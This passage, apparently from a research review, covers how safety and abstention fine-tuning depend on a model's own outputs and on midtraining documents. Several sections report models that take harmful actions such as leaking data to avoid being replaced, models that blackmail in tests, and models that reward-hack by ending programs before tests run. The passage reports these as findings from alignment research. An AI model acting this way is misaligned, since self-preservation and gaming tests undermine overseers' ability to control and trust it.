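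The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with DPO. It reports that human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, and that training towards them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. The developers switched to refusals that the model itself wrote when instructed to refuse.

### Preference pairs written by other models

DPO trains on two answers to each prompt, and different models can write them. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of producing these pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in the study had already had safety training before DPO, because each had gone through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples.

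The table shows attack success rates, the percentage of 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set for which the model's answer got the worst possible rating. "Own answers" means the model wrote several answers and a reward model, which scores answers, picked the best and worst. "Pool of 11" means the reward model picked from the answers of 11 models. In the next two columns, the preferred answer always came from GPT-4o or a larger open model, and the rejected one came from the model being trained. The last column uses the original human-labelled pairs.

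| Model | Own answers | Pool of 11 | GPT-4o preferred | Larger model preferred | Human-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 25 | 53 | 47 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 30 | 56 | 50 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 30 | 33 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 5 | 52 | 62 | 25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 30 | 66 | 69 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 39 | 66 | 68 | 41 |

All six models were safest when trained on their own answers and much less safe when the preferred answers came from a stronger model. The source of the answers made little difference to performance on general benchmarks.

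Wang and colleagues think that the models learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones by style. When GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, a simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. A model can lower the loss this way by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning what makes an answer safe. To find which feature the models might be using, the researchers tested pairs in which people had chosen the preferred answer in the original dataset and the model had written the rejected one. Matching the lengths of the answers changed the attack success rate from 51% to 49%, removing odd formatting raised it to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt gave 53%. These results suggest that if style is the cause, the feature is subtler than length, formatting or relevance.

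Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this shortcut. Suppose that one model writes all the preferred answers and uses some stylistic feature, such as bullet points, in a share p of them, while another writes all the rejected answers and uses it in a share q. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the preferred answer with accuracy

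½ + ½ · |p − q|

If a feature appears in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, a model can use that feature alone to pick the preferred answer with 80% accuracy, however large the dataset. If one model writes both answers, the feature is equally common in each and doesn't help identify the preferred one, unless the method of choosing the better answer favours it. In experiments that used general benchmarks instead of safety tests, DPO on pairs from many models improved a small OLMo2 model by 4.8 points on average, while pairs from two fixed models barely changed its average score.

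The shortcut may not fully explain the safety results. In the columns for GPT-4o and larger models, the rejected answer was the model's own, whether or not it was harmful. The models had already gone through safety training, so some of those answers were probably refusals, and DPO would have made refusals less likely. The comparison with the pool of 11 avoids this problem because a reward model chose both answers. In that comparison, the advantage of a model's own answers shrinks to between 2 and 15 points, and with 100 test prompts, only the two Llama gaps are clearly larger than chance.

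The human-labelled pairs were the same for every model, and the final rates ranged from 4% to 41%. The full table of safety results has no scores from before DPO, so this range does not show that the pairs affected the models differently.

### When a close match teaches nothing

The matching explanation fails at its limit, because the text that best matches a model is what it already writes, and training on that changes little. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this case on models already tuned to reason at length. They had Qwen3-8B answer each prompt five times and kept the prompt only if all five answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this filter about 3% of the time, and one that it answers safely 95% of the time passes about 77% of the time. The model therefore trained mostly on prompts it already handled well. The average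 of its three harmfulness scores and its rate of refusing harmless requests got slightly worse, rising from 19.6 to 21.3.

When they told the model that the harmful prompts were harmful and that it should refuse, then trained it on the resulting answers without that instruction, the score fell to 4.5. These answers still closely matched what the model would write. For Qwen3-1.7B, they had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a public safety dataset with reasoning written by a larger model. Training on such a close match could still lower the score if most of a long answer is predictable and only the few words that turn it towards refusal are unlikely. Fang and colleagues likewise got most of their improvement in Llama 3 from correcting its unsafe answers.

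Text that a model would rarely write is most useful when the model's own answers contain too little of the desired behaviour. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this with DPO on general preference data. Training the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on its own answers raised its win rate against a reference model by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for training on other models' answers. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been through SFT, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from other models'. After being trained on other models' answers, Zephyr gained more from a further round on its own answers (12.5 points) than from another on other models' (3.0), so how closely the training text should match a model's own writing can change from one stage to the next.

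Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT on mathematics worked best with problems of intermediate difficulty, and that the best difficulty rose with more data or a stronger base model. They measured difficulty by solution length, so this is only indirect evidence about perplexity.

### The same safety data in seven models

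Lee and colleagues also trained seven models on STAR-1 and, separately, on SafeChain, a safety dataset with reasoning and answers written by the large model DeepSeek-R1. Four were Qwen3 models. The other three, called R1-Distill, had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows each model's average harmful score across three test sets. Training settings differed between the datasets, so comparing models within a column is more reliable than comparing datasets across a row.

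| Starting model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Own steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 | 60.4 | 48.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 49.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 41.5 | 24.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 38.9 | 18.3 | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 39.2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 | 44.4 | 14.1 | 24.9 |

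SafeChain made all three R1-Distill models safer but the three larger Qwen3 models less safe. That fits the matching explanation, since the models that improved had already learned from the writer of the data. It also fits the simpler idea that SFT pulls every model towards one level of safety, because every model with a starting harmful score above 50 improved and every model that started below 50 got worse. But R1-Distill-8B fell to 44.4 and Qwen3-1.7B rose to 49.6, so a single level fits both results only if one of the models overshot it. Differences between training runs might explain this gap of only 5 points. The split between the two families also depends heavily on one test set, StrongREJECT, where Qwen3-8B's harmful score rose from 4.5 to 39.0 while its score on WildJailbreak fell slightly.

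STAR-1 helped all seven models, despite its much higher perplexity in the one case above, and it made R1-Distill-8B safer than that model's own answers did. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each trained on answers the other had written when told to refuse. R1-Distill-1.5B's combined safety score improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own answers. However, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, so here too the poor match hurt reasoning more than safety.

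## Teaching a model to say that it does not know

A refusal to help with counterfeiting is appropriate for any model, even one that assigns its wording a low probability. But "I don't know" is honest only from a model that lacks the fact, so the right label for a question depends on which model is being trained. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is called abstention, and researchers usually count a fact as known if the model reliably gives the right answer when asked.

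### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 100 factual questions, of which model A can answer 70 correctly and model B can answer 40. The dataset gives "I don't know" as the target response for 50 questions and the correct answer for the other 50. The table shows one way these targets could overlap with the questions each model can answer.

| Who knows the answer | Questions | Labelled "I don't know" | Wrong labels for A | Wrong labels for B |
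|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 35 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Only B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Models A and B each get 20 wrong labels, but the labels teach them different things. All 20 of A's train it to say it doesn't know facts that it does know. Five of B's do the same, while the other 15 train B to give answers that are true but that B could only guess.

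Different labels would not solve the problem. A and B differ on 40 questions, and any label on one of those questions is wrong for one of the models, so the total across both models is always at least 40 wrong labels. A dataset made for A alone would have no wrong labels for A and 40 for B.

### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of labels like B's 15 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by how reliably a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could answer them. They put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

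| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right in all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right in some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then ran SFT on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on other questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference. They did harm later, as the model learned them. A straight-line fit summarises the results:

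test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K and U are the known and unknown examples learned so far, as fractions of the whole dataset. Learning unknown facts that make up 10% of the dataset was therefore associated with a loss of about 0.8 points. In the most extreme case, when Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

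Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this decline. When half the questions in the dataset were unknown to the model, training on the original answers produced a model that answered every test question and got 43.0% right at its peak. Training on the relabelled data produced one that answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers fell too, from 43% to 36%.

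*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the harm in three models it describes as base models: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. As the smaller Qwen model learned new facts, its accuracy on known facts left out of the training data fell by about 15 points, but it stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts. Penalizing the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

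The 2024 results suggested that the model was picking up a habit of stating things without any basis. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries 10,000 invented places were in. Accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points when the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and by 2.1 points when they were codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and by at most 4 for codes. A general habit of guessing should lower accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, so they attribute the losses to interference between similar names. However, the model could have learned to guess only about realistic names, and this comparison would not detect that.

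Their mathematical account of the interference treats the model as a memory that links names to answers. The chance of losing a known fact falls as this ratio rises:

m / (η · √(S/d))

Here m is the margin between the right answer's score and the next-highest score before fine-tuning, and η is the learning rate. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the model's internal representation of the known name and those of the new names, and d is the number of dimensions in that representation. The starting model determines m and d and helps determine S. The same new facts could therefore do more damage to one model than to another, even if neither knew any of them. The formula rests on several approximations, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which facts are more at risk.

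Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also weaken abstention that it has already learned. *SEAT* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model, tended to abstain on questions about invented facts, but often answered them confidently after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts.

These experiments mostly used short questions, whereas answers in real instruction data often contain many claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked such answers claim by claim for two base models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B. They had another model write five questions about each factual claim in 3,468 training answers, then sampled two replies to each question from the base model. They kept a claim if at least two questions got a supporting reply and at most two got a contradicting one. The same model that wrote the questions then rewrote each answer without the claims that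 failed this test, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

The table shows the results when the trained models wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Base model | Training data | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rewritten for Qwen | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Original | 37.3% | 5,347 | 3 |
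| OLMo 3 7B | Rewritten for OLMo | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

Both models became more accurate, largely by saying less. In another test on Qwen, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. With 100% known claims, the trained model refused 214 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims in the rest were supported. With 50%, it refused 13 and 39.5% of its claims were supported, hardly more than the 39.1% with no known claims. Making half of the claims known therefore improved accuracy almost not at all, whereas the relation found for PaLM 2-S was a straight line. This is a single experiment on one model, so the shape of the relation remains uncertain.

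### Building labels for one model

Labeling data for abstention requires a similar estimate of what the model knows. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used a similar idea to build fine-tuning data for three LLaMA-type base models. The researchers asked the model each question once and compared its answer with the correct one. Every training record contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The unsure records therefore still trained the model on facts it did not know.

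A second version needs no correct answers to sort the questions. It asks each question ten times and measures how much the answers vary:

u = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten answers that were a. Ten identical answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest values get the "unsure" label. This version generally did better than the first at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But a fixed half is not specific to the model. In the worked example it would mark 50 questions as unsure for both A and B, although A lacks 30 answers and B lacks 60.

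Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, combined correct answers with repeated sampling. They started with Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already been tuned, and sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. By default, they counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. They paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, and each of the rest with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge. This rule is strict, because a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so it would usually learn to abstain.

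After SFT on these labels, the model abstained on 84% of the unknown test questions but also on 43% of the known ones. DPO reduced these unnecessary abstentions and raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 28.6% to 39.3%.

Later methods try to avoid doubtful labels. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes training a classifier on the model's internal activity to separate known from unknown questions, then keeping only the questions farthest from the dividing line. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces excessive abstention partly to changes in the model's knowledge during training, so a label that was right for the starting model can become wrong before training ends.

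### Training a model on another model's labels

Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. The truthful rate in the table is the percentage of test questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained when it didn't know. "Known" and "unknown" always refer to whether Llama knew the answer before training.

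| Labels made for | Truthful rate | Abstained on unknown questions | Abstained on known questions | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 74.75% | 84% | 43% | 6.00% |
| Mistral | 69.00% | 92% | 61% | 3.31% |
| Baichuan | 61.92% | 97% | 81% | 1.71% |

The borrowed labels lowered the truthful rate, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own labels. But the Mistral and Baichuan datasets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which would make any model abstain more. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, shows how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, independently of how readily it abstains. It is the difference between the abstention rates for the two kinds of question, after each rate is converted to a position on a normal curve. On these figures, d′ is about 1.18 with Llama's own labels, 1.13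 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. Mistral's labels therefore mainly made Llama more cautious and hardly affected its ability to tell what it knew. A fairer test would give all three datasets the same share of "I don't know" labels.

Training on another model's data had the opposite effect in *Do I Really Know?*, by Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026). They took tuned models and trained them to answer a question, check the answer with a second question and abstain if the results conflicted. Each training record contained a worked example of this process, with answers from one particular model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model abstained. For models trained on their own data, it gives the lowest figure from three versions of the method.

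| Model trained | Before training | Own data | Same family's data | Other family's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.7 | 24.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 28.7 | 15.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 0.3 |

Training on data from the other model family barely increased abstention. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently, but that does not explain why Gemma-2-2B learned so little from the data of Gemma-2-9B, which is in the same family. Other possible causes are that the trained model may have lacked some of the facts in the records and that text from another family may have had higher perplexity. A shortage of abstentions in the data is a less likely cause, at least for the records from Gemma-2-2B, because training on them led Gemma-2-9B to abstain on 16.8% of questions but left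 Qwen2.5-3B at its original 4.0%.

### Whether models share a sense of uncertainty

Models might still share a general sense of which questions are hard, in which case one model's labels could help another. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with larger tuned models. Llama3-70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer a question correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama3-70B would. These figures are weak evidence, though, because Llama3-70B gets about 78% of such questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

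Pooling records of right and wrong answers gave a stronger result. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including Llama3.1-8B, and it then judged Llama's answers with 82.0% accuracy, compared with 79.2% when trained on Llama's records alone. The other models' records clearly helped, but as an addition to Llama's own records, not a replacement. The predictor was also given each answer and the name of the model that wrote it, whereas a shared "I don't know" label is the same for every model.

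Overall accuracy can also hide the questions on which two models' knowledge differs. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that models often fail on the same questions, so one model's record can predict another's without capturing anything specific to the second model. In the worked example, labels made for A are right for B on the 60 questions where their knowledge agrees and wrong on all 40 where it differs. Borrowed labels can still help teach a model to abstain on obscure questions, because models often find the same questions difficult.

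## The same fine-tuning examples after training on different documents

Researchers can isolate the effect of what a model learned before fine-tuning by training identical copies of it on different documents, giving every copy the same fine-tuning and comparing the results. Any difference larger than chance must come from the documents, because nothing else differs. Comparisons between released models cannot isolate this effect. Another language model usually writes the documents, and researchers add them during midtraining, which costs far less than pretraining a model from scratch on an altered corpus.

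### One set of cheese preferences, two explanations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran this test with two Llama 3.1-8B base models. They wrote two model specs, which are documents setting out how a model should behave. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by affordability and the other by pro-America values. They trained each model on synthetic documents discussing a different spec. They then applied SFT to both models using the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences.

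The conversations are consistent with a preference for affordable things, for American things, or only for certain cheeses. A model could lower the SFT loss equally well by learning any of these preferences, so the examples alone do not determine which one it learns.

Li and colleagues then tested the models on subjects the conversations had not covered. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly.

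That last comparison matters because documents praising America could make a model more pro-America whatever training followed. To show that they change the effect of the fine-tuning, an experiment needs all four combinations of documents and conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment this way on six open models. If T is the strength of a value in a model's answers, the interaction is

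[T(documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese)] − [T(no documents, cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

| Model family | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

The six numbers above 0.06 are clearly positive, Gemma's 0.043 is barely positive, and the other five are within the noise. The same documents and conversations therefore worked together in some models but not in others, and Llama and Mistral-Nemo responded to opposite values. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their replication is approximate.

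The interaction can be positive even when the conversations weakened the value. After training on the pro-America documents, OLMo was less pro-America with the cheese conversations than without them. The interaction is still positive because the conversations lowered the score by more in the copy trained without documents.

### Documents about accepting replacement

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a safety problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking company data. They wrote a spec explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data were short conversations with reasoning that followed the spec, and none involved email agents. Unlike the Llama models in the cheese experiment,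 the two starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

The table shows the percentage of test runs in which each model took a harmful action.

| Starting model | Before | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in Qwen3, and the documents added only 7 points. In Qwen2.5, the documents accounted for 43 of the 63 points of improvement. Li and colleagues report that, in both models, training on the documents alone fell far short of combining them with fine-tuning.

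More fine-tuning can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations to reach the same level of safety, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times as many when the conversations included reasoning. With enough of those conversations, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents.

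The content of the documents also mattered. Models trained on a spec with five bare rules reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm at a rate of 20% in Qwen2.5 and 6% in Qwen3. Explaining the reasons for the rules cut these rates to 2% and 0%, while adding detailed subrules cut them to 12% and 2%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested a different model with later training that rewarded rule-breaking. It found that giving reasons made little difference and that the later training largely overrode the earlier training.

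### Two rules for assigning ships' crews

Pretraining already gives models many associations with thrift, patriotism and fear of death. Baines and colleagues wanted a task with fewer such associations, so they invented a sea-trading world in which an AI clerk decides which crew gets each trading run. The clerk can either follow a charter or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost. It excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already done three runs that week, then favours the crew with the fewest runs that year. It breaks ties by days since the last run, then by deferrals that quarter, then by registry rank.

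The researchers trained copies of the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. Every copy then received the same general instruction tuning, followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 8,192 crew assignments. In the ambiguous version of the SFT dataset, the crew that the charter selects is always the cheapest. In each of two other versions, 164 examples (2%) show the clerk following one rule when the charter and the lowest price would select different crews.

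The two rules conflict in every test case. Each entry gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that maximised profit. The remaining choices went to other crews or were unreadable.

| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
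| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the choice. After identical fine-tuning, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model maximised profit 92% of the time.

The 164 conflicting examples reduced the charter model's adherence from 90% to 13% and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. Only the charter model reversed, since the profit model still maximised profit more often than it followed the charter. Baines and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a reversal in both directions.

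The conflicting examples were stronger than their 2% share suggests, because they all favoured the same rule and the other 98% fit both rules equally well. The model trained on unrelated text made 0.67 charter choices for every profit choice. Training on the charter documents instead raised this ratio about 19-fold, and training on the profit documents cut it about 12-fold. In the model trained on unrelated text, 164 examples favouring the charter raised the ratio about 13-fold, and 164 favouring profit cut it about 12-fold. A few pages' worth of answers therefore had about as large an effect as 190 million tokens of documents.

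If the two effects multiplied, the profit model would have ended with a ratio of about 0.7 after the charter examples, which is close to its actual ratio of 0.83. The charter model would have ended near 1 after the profit examples, but it ended at 0.16, so the charter documents gave much less protection than expected. One possible reason is that choosing the cheapest crew is simpler and more familiar from pretraining than applying a list of invented rules.

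Increasing the charter documents from 190 million tokens to a billion raised adherence after the profit examples only from 13% to 17%. In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the rules about as readily as the copy trained only on ambiguous examples. But it had become sensitive to price, and followed the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive.

Among smaller models, Gemma 3 27B and 12B gave similar results, but Gemma 3 4B did not. After ambiguous examples, charter documents raised adherence from 43% to 75% in the 27B base model and from 22% to 65% in the 12B model. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the benefit disappeared in the 27B model and shrank to one percentage point in the 12B model. In the 4B model, documents had no effect after ambiguous examples at any dose tried, from 1 million to 50 million tokens. The only hint that the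 4B model had learned something came at the highest dose, when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. The charter model then followed it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on unrelated text. Nearly all these figures come from a single training run each, so small differences are unreliable.

### Conflicting examples in the email-agent test

Baines and colleagues also rebuilt the email-agent experiment and replaced some of the good answers in the fine-tuning data with bad ones meant to damage behaviour. In Qwen2.5-32B, an already tuned model, replacing 2% of the answers raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% if the model had been trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it had not. With 20% replaced, the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% were replaced.

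The documents still helped when conflicting examples made up 2% of the data, whereas the charter documents in the shipping task barely did. This is probably because the other 98% of the data demonstrated good behaviour in the email-agent experiment but was neutral in the shipping task. The documents kept the rate lower throughout, but they did not shrink the increase caused by the conflicting examples, which at 2% was 25 points with the documents and 21 without them. Baines and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the documents reduced the effect of those examples.

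### Rules that the fine-tuning examples leave out

A safety dataset cannot demonstrate every behaviour its developer wants, and developers hope that training on documents will teach the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on examples that always followed the charter, but in which only five of its seven rules ever affected the choice. The weekly limit on runs and the tie-break by deferrals never did. Models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly whether or not they had trained on the charter documents. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air's adherence was 53% with the charter documents and 19% without them, while Gemma 3 27B's was 37% and 26%.

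Some of the documents' effect came from examples inside them, which acted like fine-tuning examples in another format. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific assignment. When Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with general descriptions, adherence in Gemma 3 12B after ambiguous fine-tuning was 37%, compared with 65% for the usual documents and 22% for unrelated text.

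Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to follow rules that the examples leave out. In a second experiment, the documents described "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with eight unusual rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91% after 1,024 examples, but use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. In Gemma 4 31B, use of the other four fell from 60% to 24%. None of the example programs used the omitted rules, so the models may have learned that Python 4 code doesn't use them.

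### Whether the effect survives other kinds of training

In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own answers and training rewards the successful ones. Baines and colleagues compared this with SFT on ambiguous shipping assignments. They trained the base model of Gemma 4 26B-A4B on the documents, then added the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned version. After SFT, the charter documents raised adherence to the charter by 34 points according to the main text, or 20 according to the full results table. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and models with and without the charter documents mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew both earned the full reward in training, so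 the reward did not favour the charter.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether documents still have an effect after a large amount of unrelated training. The researchers started with a pretrained model similar in size to the reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same amount about systems that behave badly. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

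On multiple-choice questions resembling the situations in the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two document-trained models scored about the same on most tests. Where they differed, the model trained on documents portraying good behaviour was less willing to blackmail someone, but the one trained on documents portraying bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained without documents on every conversational test, so the subject of the documents may have mattered more than the behaviour they portrayed. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

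This result shows that documents of this kind had little lasting effect by themselves. It does not contradict the email-agent experiment, because OpenAI's later training contained no examples of safe behaviour for the documents to explain. OpenAI notes that using different documents, using more of them or starting earlier might work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the advantage from documents about compassion for animals also disappeared in Llama 3.1 8B, after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

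The effect lasted longer at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on documents about the company's constitution for its Claude models, along with stories about admirable AI systems. After general SFT, the model's blackmail rate in a test was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The documents and tests also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

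In an informal research update in June 2026, Google DeepMind reported mixed but mostly positive results with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote documents about a Gemini model with certain good traits, midtrained the model on them, and then ran SFT on conversations that demonstrated those traits. Four tests differed from the fine-tuning data. In one, a simulated patient pressed the model to confirm delusions. SFT improved the results on all four tests. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the benefit of SFT.

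Reaching this result took many weeks of failed attempts, in which midtraining often severely damaged the model's abilities. Google DeepMind suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a tuned one helped, because the model then had no conversational skills from SFT for the documents to erase. Early versions could also list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation, much as the charter model could recite rules that it no longer followed.

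### When earlier documents determine the outcome

Whether documents can change the effect of later training seems to depend on what the model already associates with the behaviour being trained. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an already tuned model. They used reinforcement learning on flawed programming tasks to teach the model to cheat, for example by ending a program before its tests could run. Learning to cheat like this can lead to emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that extends well beyond the original task.

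One set of documents presented this cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model trained on them spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. Another set of documents linked cheating to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave many more consequentialist reasons on ethical questions, an effect that neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning produced alone.

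Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association that later training brings out. At this scale, they conclude, the documents fail to override an association from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Their evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and they did not measure how strong the existing link was. Their explanation does fit the shipping task, where the rules were invented and the documents worked well until the examples opposed them.

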